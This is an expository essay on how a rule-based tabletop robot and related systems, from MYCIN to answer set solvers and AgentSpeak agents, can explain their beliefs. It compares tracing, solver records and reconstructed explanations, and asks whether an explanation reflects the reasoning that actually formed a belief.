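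The trees in the 2021 robot paper include circular branches. In the tree for the purple cube, the belief that the purple cube is below the blue one leads to the belief that the blue cube is above the purple one, and one branch then leads back to the first belief. Another branch uses the rule that one object is on another if it is above and touching it, so "above" also appears beneath itself. The tree for the orange cube repeats both patterns.

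The figures show only part of each tree, and the highlighted paths correctly end at the put-down actions. Mota and colleagues don't describe a check for repeated beliefs or explain how the random choice avoids a circular branch. Taken literally, their steps would expand such a branch forever, because another supporting rule is always available.

The program could avoid this by keeping a list of the beliefs it is already explaining and rejecting any rule that needs one of them. It would also have to backtrack. If it started from "above" and tried "below" first, it would find that the only rule for "below" needs "above", and it would have to go back and try "on" instead.

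Other explanation methods have had the same problem. Fandinno and Schulz discuss one that builds arguments from rules and facts. If a program contains the fact $q$ and the useless rule $q \leftarrow q$, there are infinitely many arguments for $q$, because an argument can apply the rule any number of times before it uses the fact. The LABAS Justifier, the software for this method, doesn't let an argument apply a rule repeatedly.

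A circle is acceptable in an explanation of why the robot *lacks* a belief. Before the robot observes the cubes, it doesn't believe that the blue cube is above the purple one, because the only available rule requires the purple cube to be below the blue one. It doesn't believe that either, because that would require the blue cube to be above the purple one. Pontelli and colleagues allow such circles among statements that aren't in the answer set and regard them as unavoidable.

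### When a belief depends on an absence

Many of the robot's rules have conditions of the form "not p". Tracing stops at these conditions because no rule has "not p" as its head, so the trace can show that the robot doesn't believe p, but not why.

A single rule whose body holds is enough to explain why the robot believes something, but to explain why it doesn't, we have to find a failed condition in every rule that could have produced the belief. Pontelli and colleagues show that a program can find a minimal set of such conditions in polynomial time, so a single step of this kind takes little computation.

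The explanation can still end up depending on an arbitrary choice. Eiter and colleagues illustrate this with a small program about a donkey, based on the Grimms' tale of the Bremen Town Musicians:

$$sold(D) \leftarrow donkey(D),\ old(D),\ not\ musician(D)$$

$$musician(D) \leftarrow donkey(D),\ not\ sold(D)$$

$$old(D) \leftarrow donkey(D),\ age(D, A),\ A > 10$$

The program also includes the facts that $d$ is a donkey and that $d$ is 25 years old. It has one answer set in which the donkey is sold and another in which it is a musician.

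We can check the first answer set with the reduct. Because "sold" is in the candidate set, we delete the rule for musicians. We also remove "not musician" from the rule for selling. In the simplified program, the donkey is old and therefore sold, so the minimal model matches the candidate. The second answer set passes the same test with the roles of "sold" and "musician" reversed.

Suppose the solver returns the first answer set and a person asks why the donkey is sold. A trace would list as reasons that it is a donkey, is old and isn't a musician. If the person then asks why it isn't a musician, the only reason is that it is sold. The trace is sound, but an equally sound trace from the same rules and facts would explain why the donkey is a musician, and nothing in the program favors either outcome.

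Some absences don't involve a choice. If the donkey were eight years old, it wouldn't count as old, so no rule could lead to its sale. "Not sold" would then hold in the only answer set, and the donkey would have to be a musician.

The *well-founded model* helps to separate settled absences from chosen ones. It sorts statements into true, false and undecided by alternating between a cautious and a generous estimate of what follows from the rules. For the 25-year-old donkey, the calculation goes as follows:

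1. The cautious estimate starts with what follows without any "not" condition: the two facts and "old".
2. The generous estimate accepts "not p" unless p is in the cautious estimate. This adds both "sold" and "musician".
3. The next cautious estimate accepts "not p" only if p is missing from the generous estimate. Both "sold" and "musician" are in that estimate, so nothing new follows and the calculation stops.

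Statements in the final cautious estimate are true in every answer set, and those missing from the final generous estimate are false in every answer set. "Sold" and "musician" are in the generous estimate but not the cautious one, so they are undecided. An explanation can therefore mark "not a musician" as an assumption.

### The exception behind the ball on the small cube

When a person asked the tabletop robot about the tennis ball on the small blue cube, the robot cited an observation but left out the exception it had assumed.

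The default about small bases constrains the robot's plans, so under the ordinary rules no plan can put the ball on the cube. Mota and colleagues give every default a consistency-restoring rule, and the robot uses the one for this default to remove the conflict.

A longer trace wouldn't have revealed the exception. The belief about the ball's position has one obvious support besides the observation, the causal law for putting things down. Tracing that law would lead back to the robot's action at step 1 and end there. The exception supports neither the observation nor the action's effect. It only removed an obstacle to the plan, so a trace of the result doesn't pass through it.

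The robot's other kinds of answer wouldn't help much either. A description of the plan lists only the two actions, and the robot's method for justifying an action doesn't work for the last action of a plan. To find out more, the person would have to ask why the robot believed that the stack wouldn't be unstable, and the tracing program would have to treat the consistency-restoring rule as a support. An accurate answer would then be that the robot had no evidence that this stack was stable, but assumed an exception because it couldn't otherwise do what the person asked.

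Designers can label such assumptions in the text of an explanation. In the circuit example, Cabalar and colleagues mark each supposed event as a hypothesis, as in "Hypothesis: there has been a power surge at 1". The program generates these events with a pair of rules like those about the donkey, under which an event occurs unless it doesn't and doesn't occur unless it does. xclingo's explanations omit the "not" conditions that would reveal this choice, so a reader can tell that the surge is a guess only because the programmers wrote "Hypothesis" in the message.

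### Beliefs that persist over time

Rules of inertia create long chains of support in which each step depends partly on nothing having changed the value. In the circuit program, a component keeps its value from the previous step if nothing caused it to change. A full explanation of why the light is off at step 20 would have to include why it was off at step 19 and why nothing has turned it on since, and then do the same for every earlier step.

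Cabalar and colleagues leave both parts out. They give the inertia rule no label, and xclingo skips any step without one, so its explanation for step 20 looks the same as for step 1. xclingo also never uses a "not" condition in a derivation. They argue that the explanation would otherwise have to list every combination of actions that could have changed the light but didn't occur. In their view, this information might help explain why nobody turned the light on, but it is irrelevant to why the light stayed off.

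The number of explanations can grow exponentially, as an example from Fandinno and Schulz shows. Pressing switches a and b together turns a light on, and pressing c and d together turns it off. Somebody presses a and b at step 0, and nobody presses any switch after that. To explain why the light is still on, we have to explain why it didn't go off at each later step. Since turning it off requires both c and d, a minimal explanation can cite either missing press. That gives at least two options per idle step, so after ten idle steps there are at least $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ explanations.

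Fandinno and Schulz report exponential growth of this kind for two well-known methods that explain absences. The algebraic method described above avoids it by treating absences as defaults that need no explanation. Its explanation grows by one link per idle step, or not at all if the designer omits the inertia rules.

Another argument comes from how people think about causes. Fandinno and Schulz describe a fatal shooting that many things could have prevented, such as wet gunpowder or a bulletproof vest. It would be odd to say that the victim died because the gunpowder was dry. They cite Hitchcock and Knobe, who found that people ordinarily understand causes as departures from what is normal.

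But an absence can also be the main thing a person needs to know. In the circuit's answer set with only a power surge, the surge damages the relay, so the relay never closes s2. xclingo's tree for the dark bulb gives one reason, that s2 was open at the start, and the surge appears only in the separate tree for the relay. Switch s2 stays open at step 1 because it was open before and nothing closed it. The surge explains only why nothing closed it, and xclingo doesn't trace that condition. Someone who has just closed s1 and is waiting for the light would want to know about the surge.

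Fandinno and Schulz make a similar point with an example about James Bond. An enemy drugs his drink, and the drug will paralyse him unless he has taken an antidote. Bond gets the antidote every day except on holidays. If he is paralysed on a holiday, the basic algebraic explanation includes only the drug. An extended version also includes the fact that the holiday allowed the drug to work.

The tabletop robot's rule against putting down an object has only one condition, that the robot doesn't believe the object is in its hand. A tracing program that ignored "not" conditions would therefore give an empty explanation of why the robot didn't put down the book.

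The argument-based method is a compromise that explains an absence only if the rules and facts provide some way to derive the missing statement. In a variation on the shooting, the victim wears a damaged bulletproof vest. The vest would normally have been an exception, so the explanation includes the damage. If the victim has no vest, the method takes the absence of that exception as given. This seems close to what a listener would want, but the method still leads to exponential growth under inertia.

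### What the explanation tools report

Several tools can explain the absences that the robot's tracing program can't. They differ mainly in how much of the reasoning they include.

Pontelli and colleagues introduced **off-line justifications**, which are graphs that cover both true and false statements. A branch can end at a fact, at a statement that no rule could produce, or at an assumption. A true statement can't be an assumption or support itself through a circle of positive conditions, so a branch for a true belief has to go back to rules or facts.

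The assumptions must also be enough to recover the answer set. To test this, we delete every rule that could produce an assumed-false statement and compute the well-founded model of the remaining rules. If we assume that the donkey isn't a musician and delete the rule for musicians, the sale follows and no statement is left undecided. The graph shows the assumption but gives no reason for it, because the program contains none.

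**xASP2** builds on this method. It first computes the well-founded model, then looks for a minimal set of further statements to assume false, so that an explanation doesn't assume anything that follows from its other assumptions. For the sold donkey, xASP2 displays a graph that leads to the donkey's age and to a separately coloured node for the assumption that the donkey isn't a musician.

xclingo uses support graphs, in which each statement in the answer set carries the label of one rule that supports it, with links from the statements in that rule's positive conditions. Only a graph without circles counts as an explanation. For the cubes, this excludes the graph in which "above" and "below" support each other and keeps the one that starts from "on". For the donkey, xclingo's explanation is that it is sold because it is a donkey and is old, which leaves out that it could have been a musician.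 xclingo also can't explain why a statement is missing from the answer set.

UCOREXPLAIN turns the question into a search for a contradiction. To explain why the donkey is sold, it makes the program inconsistent if the donkey is sold, then looks for a set of rules from which a contradiction follows by simple derivation steps. The user can rank the rules by preference, so that the robot's choice is no longer random.

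UCOREXPLAIN can also justify a statement by a rule that doesn't have that statement as its head. For example, the donkey must be a musician if it isn't sold, so if it isn't a musician, it must be sold. This is valid reasoning about a given answer set, but it uses the rule in reverse, and the robot's tracing program would never find it.

The LABAS Justifier implements the argument-based method and leaves out the intermediate rules. In the shooting example, it connects the death directly to the pulled trigger and skips the gunpowder, the bullet and the wound. Such an explanation could connect the purple cube directly to the action of putting the blue cube on it, without the lines about "below", "above" and "on". The drawback is that two derivations from the same facts can look almost identical. Fandinno and Schulz give an example in which only the names of the arguments differ.

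The method also handles choices differently from xASP2. In the donkey example, it would count "not a musician" as support for the sale, then explain that the argument for being a musician fails because the donkey is sold. The reader would see a circle of competing arguments, whereas xASP2 would show an assumption.

**s(CASP)** works backwards from a question and finds an answer set as it goes. In its explanation of the donkey's sale, there is no evidence that the donkey is a musician because the program assumes that the donkey is sold. The statement that the person asked about therefore reappears as an assumption in its own explanation. This circularity accurately reflects how the two rules depend on each other.

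A person who asks about the donkey may want to know why it was sold *rather than* made a musician. Eiter and colleagues answer such questions by looking for the smallest change to the program that would lead to the other outcome. They add a rule that no musician may be older than 21, so the 25-year-old donkey has to be sold, and the explanation identifies this rule as the obstacle. Without the rule, no change would be needed, because the program already has an answer set in which the donkey is a musician. The person would then learn that the rules don't favour either outcome.

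### Questions that the tools don't cover

The tools also differ in the programs they accept. Eiter and colleagues compare the tools' support for four common extensions of the language. A disjunctive rule has a head of the form "A or B". A choice rule lets the solver select from a list. A weak constraint adds a penalty instead of forbidding an outcome. An aggregate counts or sums items.

| Tool | Explains missing statements | Disjunction | Choice rules | Weak constraints | Aggregates |
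|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xASP2 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| xclingo | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| UCOREXPLAIN | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| LABAS Justifier | yes | no | no | no | no |
| s(CASP) | yes | no | no | no | no |

The comparison doesn't cover the consistency-restoring rules that the tabletop robot uses for its exceptions. A designer who wanted to use one of these tools to explain the ball on the small cube would first have to check whether the tool handles such a rule, or rewrite the rule in a form the tool accepts.

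The lack of support for weak constraints matters when a person asks why the robot considers its plan the best. Programmers can use the penalties from these constraints to rank plans, for instance by length. Eiter and colleagues found no method designed to explain why a plan is the best. They suggest adding a constraint that requires a lower penalty and then explaining why the new program has no answer set.

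Many other questions reduce to explaining why a program has no answer set. If a person asks why every possible plan begins by moving the blue cube, for example, a program could forbid that move and explain why no plan remains. Explanations of this kind come mostly from debugging tools, which can identify a minimal set of rules that can't all hold together. Eiter and colleagues say it is unclear how to present such a set to non-experts. A good explanation might also depend on a fact that appears in none of the rules. If a map needs more colours than are available, the clearest reason may be a group of regions that all border each other, but nobody knows how to derive that kind of explanation automatically.

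There is no method for answering questions about several answer sets together. A person might ask why three of the robot's plans all leave the blue cube on the table, or why there are so many plans, but current tools can only explain each answer set separately. Eiter and colleagues note that a large number of answer sets may mean that the program lacks a restriction or that many of the solutions are symmetrical.

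Nearly all of these methods have trouble with large programs, because reconstructing the reasoning behind the results can take a lot of computation. Most also work on instantiated rules, in which specific values have replaced the variables. They might therefore explain separately why each of five cubes can't go on the duck, even though one general rule covers all five. Of the tools in the survey, only s(CASP) keeps the variables and justifies the particular values it gives them.

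## Whether the trace matches the reasoning that formed the belief

The tabletop robot's tracing program starts only after the solver has finished. A program could instead keep a record while it reasons, then read back the relevant part when someone asks. One of the first programs that could explain itself worked this way.

### MYCIN's record

MYCIN was a medical program of the 1970s that advised doctors on infections. To settle a goal, such as identifying an organism, it tried the rules that could settle it and turned their unresolved conditions into new goals. It asked the doctor for whatever it couldn't work out. Every question therefore came from a rule that MYCIN was considering, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. Shortliffe, one of the developers, had added a debugging command that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an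 English version would partly justify the question to a doctor.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a dialogue with the resulting commands, WHY and HOW, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN then prints its current goal, which is to determine the organism's category, along with Rule 037. It has already established three of the rule's conditions: the organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient didn't catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence, with a certainty of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up to the next goal, determining the organism's identity, and prints Rule 003.

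HOW traces the reasoning in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, the program cites Rule 027. When the doctor asks how it established the stain, it returns "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

This looks much like a trace of the robot's beliefs, but MYCIN doesn't search for supporting rules afterwards. During the consultation it builds a history tree with a node for each goal. The node lists the rules that MYCIN tried, whether each succeeded, and which condition failed if it didn't. Rule 009, for example, would have suggested the genus Neisseria for a round gram-negative organism, and the tree marks it as failed. (The printed tree blames the first condition, the stain, but the dialogue makes that condition true. The second, the shape, is presumably meant.)

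The tree also preserves the order of events. When a user asks how MYCIN knows that the organism is *E. coli*, it reports that Rule 021 brought the certainty to 0.47, Rule 084 to 0.55 and Rule 003 to 0.74, and it gives the last question it had asked before each conclusion. A program given only the rules and the final 0.74 could identify the three rules but not their order.

Even so, MYCIN's explanations depended on both the record and its developers' knowledge of how the program applied rules, which they wrote directly into the explanation routines. These routines didn't inspect the code that applied the rules, so if someone had changed that code without updating the routines, MYCIN could have given a wrong explanation from an accurate record.

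### A solver run beside its trace

MYCIN's steps were rule applications, so a list of them made a readable explanation. An answer set solver takes other kinds of steps as well. Pontelli and colleagues describe SMODELS, an early solver that starts with every statement undecided and settles them with these operations:

- If a rule's body holds, make its head true.
- If every rule for a statement has failed, make the statement false.
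- If a statement is true and only one rule can still produce it, make that rule's whole body hold.
- If a statement is false and all but one of the conditions in a rule for it hold, make the remaining condition fail.
- If some statements could only support one another in a circle, make them all false.
- If nothing else applies, guess.

Only the first operation corresponds to a step in the robot's traces. The third runs the opposite way, from a rule's head to its body. Suppose the robot's goal requires the yellow ball to be on the orange cube at step 4, and the ball is somewhere else at step 3. Putting the ball down is the only way to get it there, so a solver can infer the action from the result, whereas a trace would give the action as the reason for the result.

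The donkey program from the previous section shows how a guess can also reverse the order. The program allows an old donkey to be either sold or a musician, but not both. SMODELS could proceed like this:

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept the facts | d is a donkey, aged 25 |
| 2 | Apply the rule for "old" | d is old |
| 3 | Guess | d is sold |
| 4 | Reject the only rule for "musician", which requires "not sold" | d is not a musician |

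A trace explaining why d was sold gives "d isn't a musician" as one reason. But in this run, the solver inferred that d wasn't a musician from its guess that d was sold. Pontelli and colleagues give an example of the same form, in which the solver guesses a statement b, infers that a is false, and produces a graph in which b depends on a being false.

The solver could instead have guessed at step 3 that the donkey wasn't a musician, then used the selling rule to derive the sale. In that case the trace would match the computation, but the answer set and the trace would be the same as before, so nobody could tell from the trace which run had taken place.

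A trace also omits failed guesses. In another of Pontelli and colleagues' examples, the solver guesses that p is false, derives q and r from the guess, and then derives p. It now has one justification for p being true and another for p being false, so it has to abandon the guess. Newer solvers such as clasp also learn from conflicts by identifying the combination of choices that caused the contradiction and storing a constraint that forbids it. The constraint can affect the rest of the search, but it can't appear in a trace because it isn't a rule in the knowledge base.

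Pontelli and colleagues argue against showing users the solver's whole run, because it would include failed paths that have nothing to do with the final answer, mix the work on one statement with the work on many others, and include repeated steps. If s follows from a fact t, a person who asks about s doesn't need to know that the solver also examined a rule requiring r, which is false.

### Following the solver as it works

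Their alternative is the on-line justification, which follows the computation but organises it by statement. They represent a run as a sequence $M_0, M_1, \dots, M_k$, where each $M_i$ contains the statements that the solver has made true or false so far. Each $M_i$ gets a snapshot with three parts:

$$S(M_i) = \langle \mathit{Off},\ \mathit{On},\ D \rangle$$

$D$ is the set of settled statements that already have a complete justification. *Off* contains a graph for each statement in $D$, of the same kind as the off-line justifications for finished answer sets. *On* contains a provisional graph for every other settled statement, and in some of these graphs the only reason given for the statement is that the solver assumed it.

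To find the true statements in $D$, the program repeatedly applies an operator to the solver's current assignment $J$ and the part $I$ that it has justified so far:

$$\Gamma_I(J) = I^+ \cup \{\, p \in J^+ : \text{some rule in } P \text{ has head } p \text{ and a body that holds in } I \,\}$$

Here $P$ is the set of rules, and the plus sign selects the true statements. The operator adds a statement if the solver has made it true and some rule derives it from statements already justified. A companion operator collects the false statements. A statement that the solver has made false counts as a justified assumption if it occurs after "not" in some rule and the well-founded model leaves it undecided.

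After step 3 of the donkey run, the facts and "old" are in $D$, and "sold" has only a provisional graph that marks it as assumed. After step 4, the solver has made "musician" false, which counts as an assumption. The selling rule can now justify "sold", so "sold" moves into $D$ and is no longer marked as assumed.

Pontelli and colleagues prove that the last snapshot of a successful run always consists of off-line justifications, so it is no more faithful than a trace built after the run. Only the earlier snapshots show that the solver guessed the sale.

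Recording all this slows the solver, and programmers must request it separately for each part of a program. The modified SMODELS keeps a compact log of key events and undoes entries when the solver backtracks, so abandoned guesses presumably disappear from it. Programmers can also pause a run, for example when a particular statement receives a value, and inspect the justifications at that point.

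The explanation would be closer to the computation if the solver worked by applying rules. Eiter and colleagues describe such a solver, ASPeRiX, which chooses which rules to apply rather than which statements to make true or false. Its reason for a statement is a set of instantiated rules that derive it. For the donkey, it would choose to apply the selling rule, so an explanation that cited this rule would match what the solver did. The explanation would still not include a reason for choosing that rule over the one for musicians.

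A faithful record can also be less informative than a reconstruction. The large ball on the rubber duck is unstable for two reasons, the duck's irregular surface and the difference in size. SMODELS applies a rule only if its head isn't already true, so it derives the belief from whichever rule it happens to reach first and never applies the other. A faithful record would name only the first rule, but a person who wants to make the stack stable needs to know both reasons.

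### What an accurate record leaves out

MYCIN accurately recorded its reasoning, but its explanations disappointed people who wanted to learn medicine from it. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes Clancey's attempt to build a teaching program, GUIDON, on MYCIN's rules. He was surprised by how little the explanations could help a student.

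One of his examples is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule contains neither fact, so MYCIN could report that it had used the rule but couldn't explain why the rule was right.

MYCIN never reasoned about teeth, so its trace left out none of its reasoning. Clancey suggests that doctors often don't reason about teeth either. When he and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules they followed, many couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps are the same for every patient, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give a similar example, a rule that recommends carbenicillin together with another type of antibiotic but doesn't include the fact that the two drugs strengthen each other.

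The rules also left MYCIN's strategy unstated. A rule about patients on steroids lists the condition that the infection is meningitis before the condition that it is bacterial. This order determined what MYCIN investigated first, but the doctor who chose it hadn't recorded why. MYCIN tried the rules themselves in numerical order, which reflected only when someone had typed them in. If a doctor asked why it had considered alcoholism before steroids, the faithful answer would be that Rule 535 comes before Rule 543.

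Some conditions in MYCIN's rules serve only to prevent silly questions. One rule requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, but a student could easily mistake it for medical evidence.

Clancey later regretted labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He thought it would have been more accurate to call them the team's representations of what three doctors knew.

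The tabletop robot has the same gap. It can explain that a stack is unstable because the lower object has an irregular surface, but its rule contains nothing about contact points or centres of mass. Tracing can't explain why irregular surfaces cause instability, because it uses rules to explain beliefs and has no way to explain the rules themselves.

William Swartout developed XPLAIN (1983) in response to this problem. He rebuilt part of a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. He gave an automatic programmer a model of the relevant physiology and some general principles of treatment, and it derived the advice program from them. XPLAIN kept a record of this derivation and used it to answer users' questions. When a user asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous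 rhythm, so the dose should be lower. This explanation was faithful to how the program came to be written, but the program didn't go through that physiology for each patient.

### Explanations that depart from the computation

Clancey also tried adding medical reasons to finished rules. He wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the rule about alcoholics, the program gave the reason that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. But he doubted that MYCIN should reason through these steps, because doctors can't directly confirm many of them. Doctors often work out how an organism entered the body only after they have diagnosed the infection.

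In *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992), Michael Wick and William Thompson argued that a trace of a program's steps suits the engineers who maintain it much better than the people who use it. A good explanation for users may have to reorganise the reasoning and add knowledge that the program never used. They therefore separated explanation more completely from the program's reasoning, treating it as a problem with its own knowledge and its own method of solution.

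This argument is persuasive when the goal is teaching. A student who learns about the blackened teeth will probably remember the tetracycline rule, and may recognise a similar danger in another drug. But once an explanation no longer has to match the computation, its accuracy depends entirely on the added knowledge. Clancey reports that medical students learned to associate low glucose in spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this explanation. It still works as a memory aid, but a student who drew further conclusions from it could be wrong.

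The explanation a designer needs for debugging depends on the suspected fault. Suppose the solver works correctly and the robot has a false belief because one of its rules is wrong. Any sound trace of the belief must include at least one false rule, observation or assumption, since valid steps from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion. The designer doesn't need to know what the solver guessed. But if a neural network produced the judgement and the trace cites a rule instead, the designer may try to correct the wrong component. The designer also needs a record of the run when the solver is slow or failing.

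An investigator assessing accountability may want to know whether the robot's information at the time justified its action. A reconstruction can establish that if it uses the rules and observations the robot had then. A reconstruction isn't enough to show what led the robot to act, and a persuasive one could do harm, because a company could add a sensible rule after an accident and then produce a sound explanation that made the robot's earlier behaviour look justified.

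### When the rules have changed

The tabletop robot could produce such an explanation without anyone intending it, because its rules change as it learns. In the dialogue about the green cylinder (Mota and Sridharan's "green can"), the robot says it left the cylinder alone because a white block was on it. It can trace its belief about the block's position to its own action only after learning the causal law for putting things down.

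The robot evidently had the belief before it knew the law, because it had just used the belief to explain why it left the can alone. So if the dialogue describes one continuous episode, the law can't have produced the original belief. Mota and Sridharan don't say where the belief came from. The most likely source is a camera observation, but then the robot should have been able to answer that it had observed the block on the can, as it does for other beliefs in the same scene. It's also puzzling that the robot could plan to put a pitcher on a red block, since this would seem to require the same causal law. Perhaps Mota and Sridharan removed the law only to illustrate how it affects explanations.

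Whatever its source, the later answer is right that the block was on the can because the robot had put it there. It may also explain why the robot *now* believes the block was there at step 5, since once the law is in the knowledge base, the robot can compute a new answer set in which the action at step 4 supports that belief. But the person asked why the robot believed it at the time, and a rule the robot learned later can't have been part of the reason.

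A trace can also mislead after the robot deletes a learned rule, which it does when it hasn't used or relearned the rule for long enough. If that rule produced a belief, a later trace of the belief might find no support, or might find a different rule that played no part at the time. A revised rule can be even more confusing. Suppose the robot judged a large object on a small one to be unstable, under a rule that covered all such stacks, and its designers later added the condition "unless it believes the stack is stable". A trace of that earlier judgment could then list the lack of such a belief as a reason, although the original rule didn't depend on it.

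### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Philosophers discuss a similar problem in people. They call the connection between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it the *basing relation*. Someone can have an excellent reason to believe something but believe it for a bad one. For example, a juror may have heard conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty but believe it only because of how the defendant looks. Philosophers say the juror has *propositional* justification, because the evidence supports his belief, but lacks *doxastic* justification, because his belief isn't based on that evidence.

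A sound trace shows that the robot has support for the belief, given its rules and observations. This is something like propositional justification. The trace must also be faithful to show that the robot holds the belief *because of* that support. For example, after learning the causal law, the robot has a good reason to believe that the block was on the can, but it originally based that belief on something else.

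Many philosophers think that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason helps to cause or sustain it. Keith Lehrer challenged this view in 1971 with the example of a lawyer who becomes convinced by tarot cards that his client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and sees that it is valid, but only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer held that the lawyer still knows that his client is innocent. On a view like his, we could evaluate a robot's belief by the support the robot can now give for it, whatever originally produced it. That might be enough for someone deciding whether to trust the belief, but not for an engineer who wants to find an unreliable source that led the robot to form it.

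Engineers can delete a rule, rerun the robot's software on the same observations, and see whether the belief disappears, an experiment that can't be done on jurors. If the belief disappears, it depended on that rule. If it remains, the solver might still have used the rule. For example, deleting the rule about irregular surfaces wouldn't change the belief that the ball on the duck is unstable, because the rule about size would still support it.

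### Storing reasons when beliefs form

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) recorded reasons as a program formed its beliefs. Whenever the program drew a conclusion, it gave the system a justification with two lists: statements it had to believe and statements it had to *not* believe. For the donkey's sale, the first list would contain "donkey" and "old", and the second would contain "musician". If the program later came to believe that the donkey was a musician, the system could follow the recorded justifications and withdraw the conclusion about the sale, along with everything that depended on it.

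Doyle's main purpose was to keep beliefs up to date, but the links also supplied explanations. These explanations may not show why the program first adopted a belief. A belief can have several justifications, and the system selects one as its current support. If that one fails, the system switches to another that still holds. To explain the original adoption, it would have to keep a dated record of its earlier selection.

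For the tabletop robot, getting the reasons would probably be harder than storing the data. Designers would have to modify the solver to output its reasons, decide what to do with its guesses and backtracking, and keep every old version of a rule that a stored reason refers to. In a scene with nine objects and seven position words, there are $9 \times 8 \times 7 = 504$ possible statements about the position of one object relative to another, or 5,040 over ten steps, which is very little data for a modern computer.

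A less demanding option is to save the knowledge base and the answer set each time the robot makes a decision. The tracing program could then use the saved versions, so it would never include a rule that the robot learned afterwards. It still couldn't show which of two supporting rules the solver had used, or what the solver had guessed.

### Explanation rules for recorded actions

In *AgentSpeaX* (2026), Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues presented a method that uses formal rules to select reasons from stored records of a software agent's run. The method is for agents written in AgentSpeak(L), a language in which programmers specify beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan has a trigger, a context (what the agent must believe before it can use the plan) and a body of actions and subgoals. While the agent runs, the software records its beliefs, the plans it starts and the steps it takes, all with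 time stamps.

An explanation is a set of factors of three types: a goal the agent was pursuing, a condition it believed, or a preference for one plan over another. Each factor has a time. One of the rules for finding them is

$$\frac{P \in tr(ag,t_s)|_{Pl} \qquad x \in^{*} body(P) \qquad tr(ag,t_s)|_{B} \models context(P)}{B{:}(context(P),\,t_s) \in Explain^{*}(ag,\,tr(ag),\,x,\,t)}$$

The conditions above the line require that the record $tr$ of agent $ag$ contain plan $P$ at time $t_s$, that step $x$ belong to $P$ or to a plan for one of its subgoals, and that the agent believed the context of $P$ at $t_s$. If all three hold, the agent's belief in that context is part of the explanation of why it did $x$ at the later time $t$. If the record doesn't contain $x$ at time $t$, the agent doesn't invent a reason for it.

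The test case is a simulated cleaning robot that checks one location after another. When asked why the robot picked up garbage at time 2, the explainer lists the belief that there was garbage at the robot's location, several goals such as taking the garbage away, and an alternative plan that didn't apply because it could be used only if there was no garbage. It also lists the belief at time 1 that there was no garbage, which would contradict the first reason without time stamps. Few people would mention this earlier belief, but the explainer includes it because finding nothing at time 1 made the robot move on and check again, which led to the pick-up.

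Winikoff and colleagues state that their explanations may include unnecessary factors but not incorrect ones. They don't give a formal proof, and the claim depends on several assumptions. One is that each step appears in the body of at most one plan instance, unless the programmer gives the copies different names. Otherwise the explainer could attribute a step to a plan that didn't cause it. In Jason, the version of the language they use, an agent takes the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. The explainer can report that an earlier plan didn't apply, but the program may not include the reason for the order, just as MYCIN's rules didn't.

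The prototype is incomplete. It can record an agent's execution, but Winikoff and colleagues translated the cleaning robot's record into the explainer's format by hand. The method also explains beliefs in less depth than actions. It can expand a simple rule, such as "a room is dirty if it contains debris", but it doesn't trace recursive rules, rules with default negation, or rules that depend on several alternative derivations. The tabletop robot uses recursive rules for inertia and position words, default negation for exceptions, and sometimes several rules for the same belief. A record like AgentSpeaX's could show that such a robot left a ball where it was because it believed a stack would be unstable, but usually not how its rules produced that belief.

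## Observations at the end of the trace: certainty and meaning

Even a complete record of how a robot's rules produced a belief has to start somewhere, often with an observation in the tabletop robot's case. A person who accepts the answer "I observed the red cube below the blue cube" must assume that the robot recognised the scene correctly and that its symbol "below" refers to the same relation as the English word.

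### From an image to a fact

The robot photographs the table from above and from the front. It models spatial words with learned histograms, which record how often measurements fall into each range of values, and revises them when people give it feedback. To label a new pair of objects, the software builds histograms from the image and measures how closely they resemble the learned ones.

Each observation has a probability, but the robot's rules treat all observations above Mota and colleagues' threshold of about 0.9 the same way, whether the probability is 0.91 or 0.999.

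Information is also lost when an observation falls below the threshold. An observation at 0.89 adds nothing to the knowledge base, and its absence can affect the robot's behaviour through default negation. Suppose the robot's sensors make it 89% probable that a book is in its hand, and it has no other evidence. The robot can't put the book down because it doesn't believe it is holding it. An explanation from the knowledge base could include only that the robot didn't know whether it was holding the book, not that its sensors had made this quite probable.

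Sridharan describes a later version of the robot that uses probabilities for longer. It plans in terms of rooms and whole objects, then carries out each step by reasoning probabilistically about grid cells and parts of objects. When a detailed outcome is probable enough, the robot records it as having happened and adds the corresponding outcome to the record it uses for planning. One of Sridharan's examples of uncertain perception is "I am 90% certain I saw the robotics book in the study". If the robot added that observation to its record, a trace could end at the book's location without showing that the robot was only 90% certain.

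### Combining uncertain observations

The robot's answer about the unstable object ob1 depends on three observations: ob2 is below ob1, ob2 is small, and ob1 is big. Suppose each has a probability of 0.9, just enough to pass the threshold. If the three are independent, the probability that they are all correct is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

There is more than a 25% chance that at least one of these three reasons is false, but the robot states them all without qualification. With seven such observations, the chance that at least one is false rises to about 52%.

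The figure of 0.729 applies only to this support for the belief. The object might be unstable for another reason, such as an irregular surface beneath it. It might also be stable despite all three observations, if the rule has an exception.

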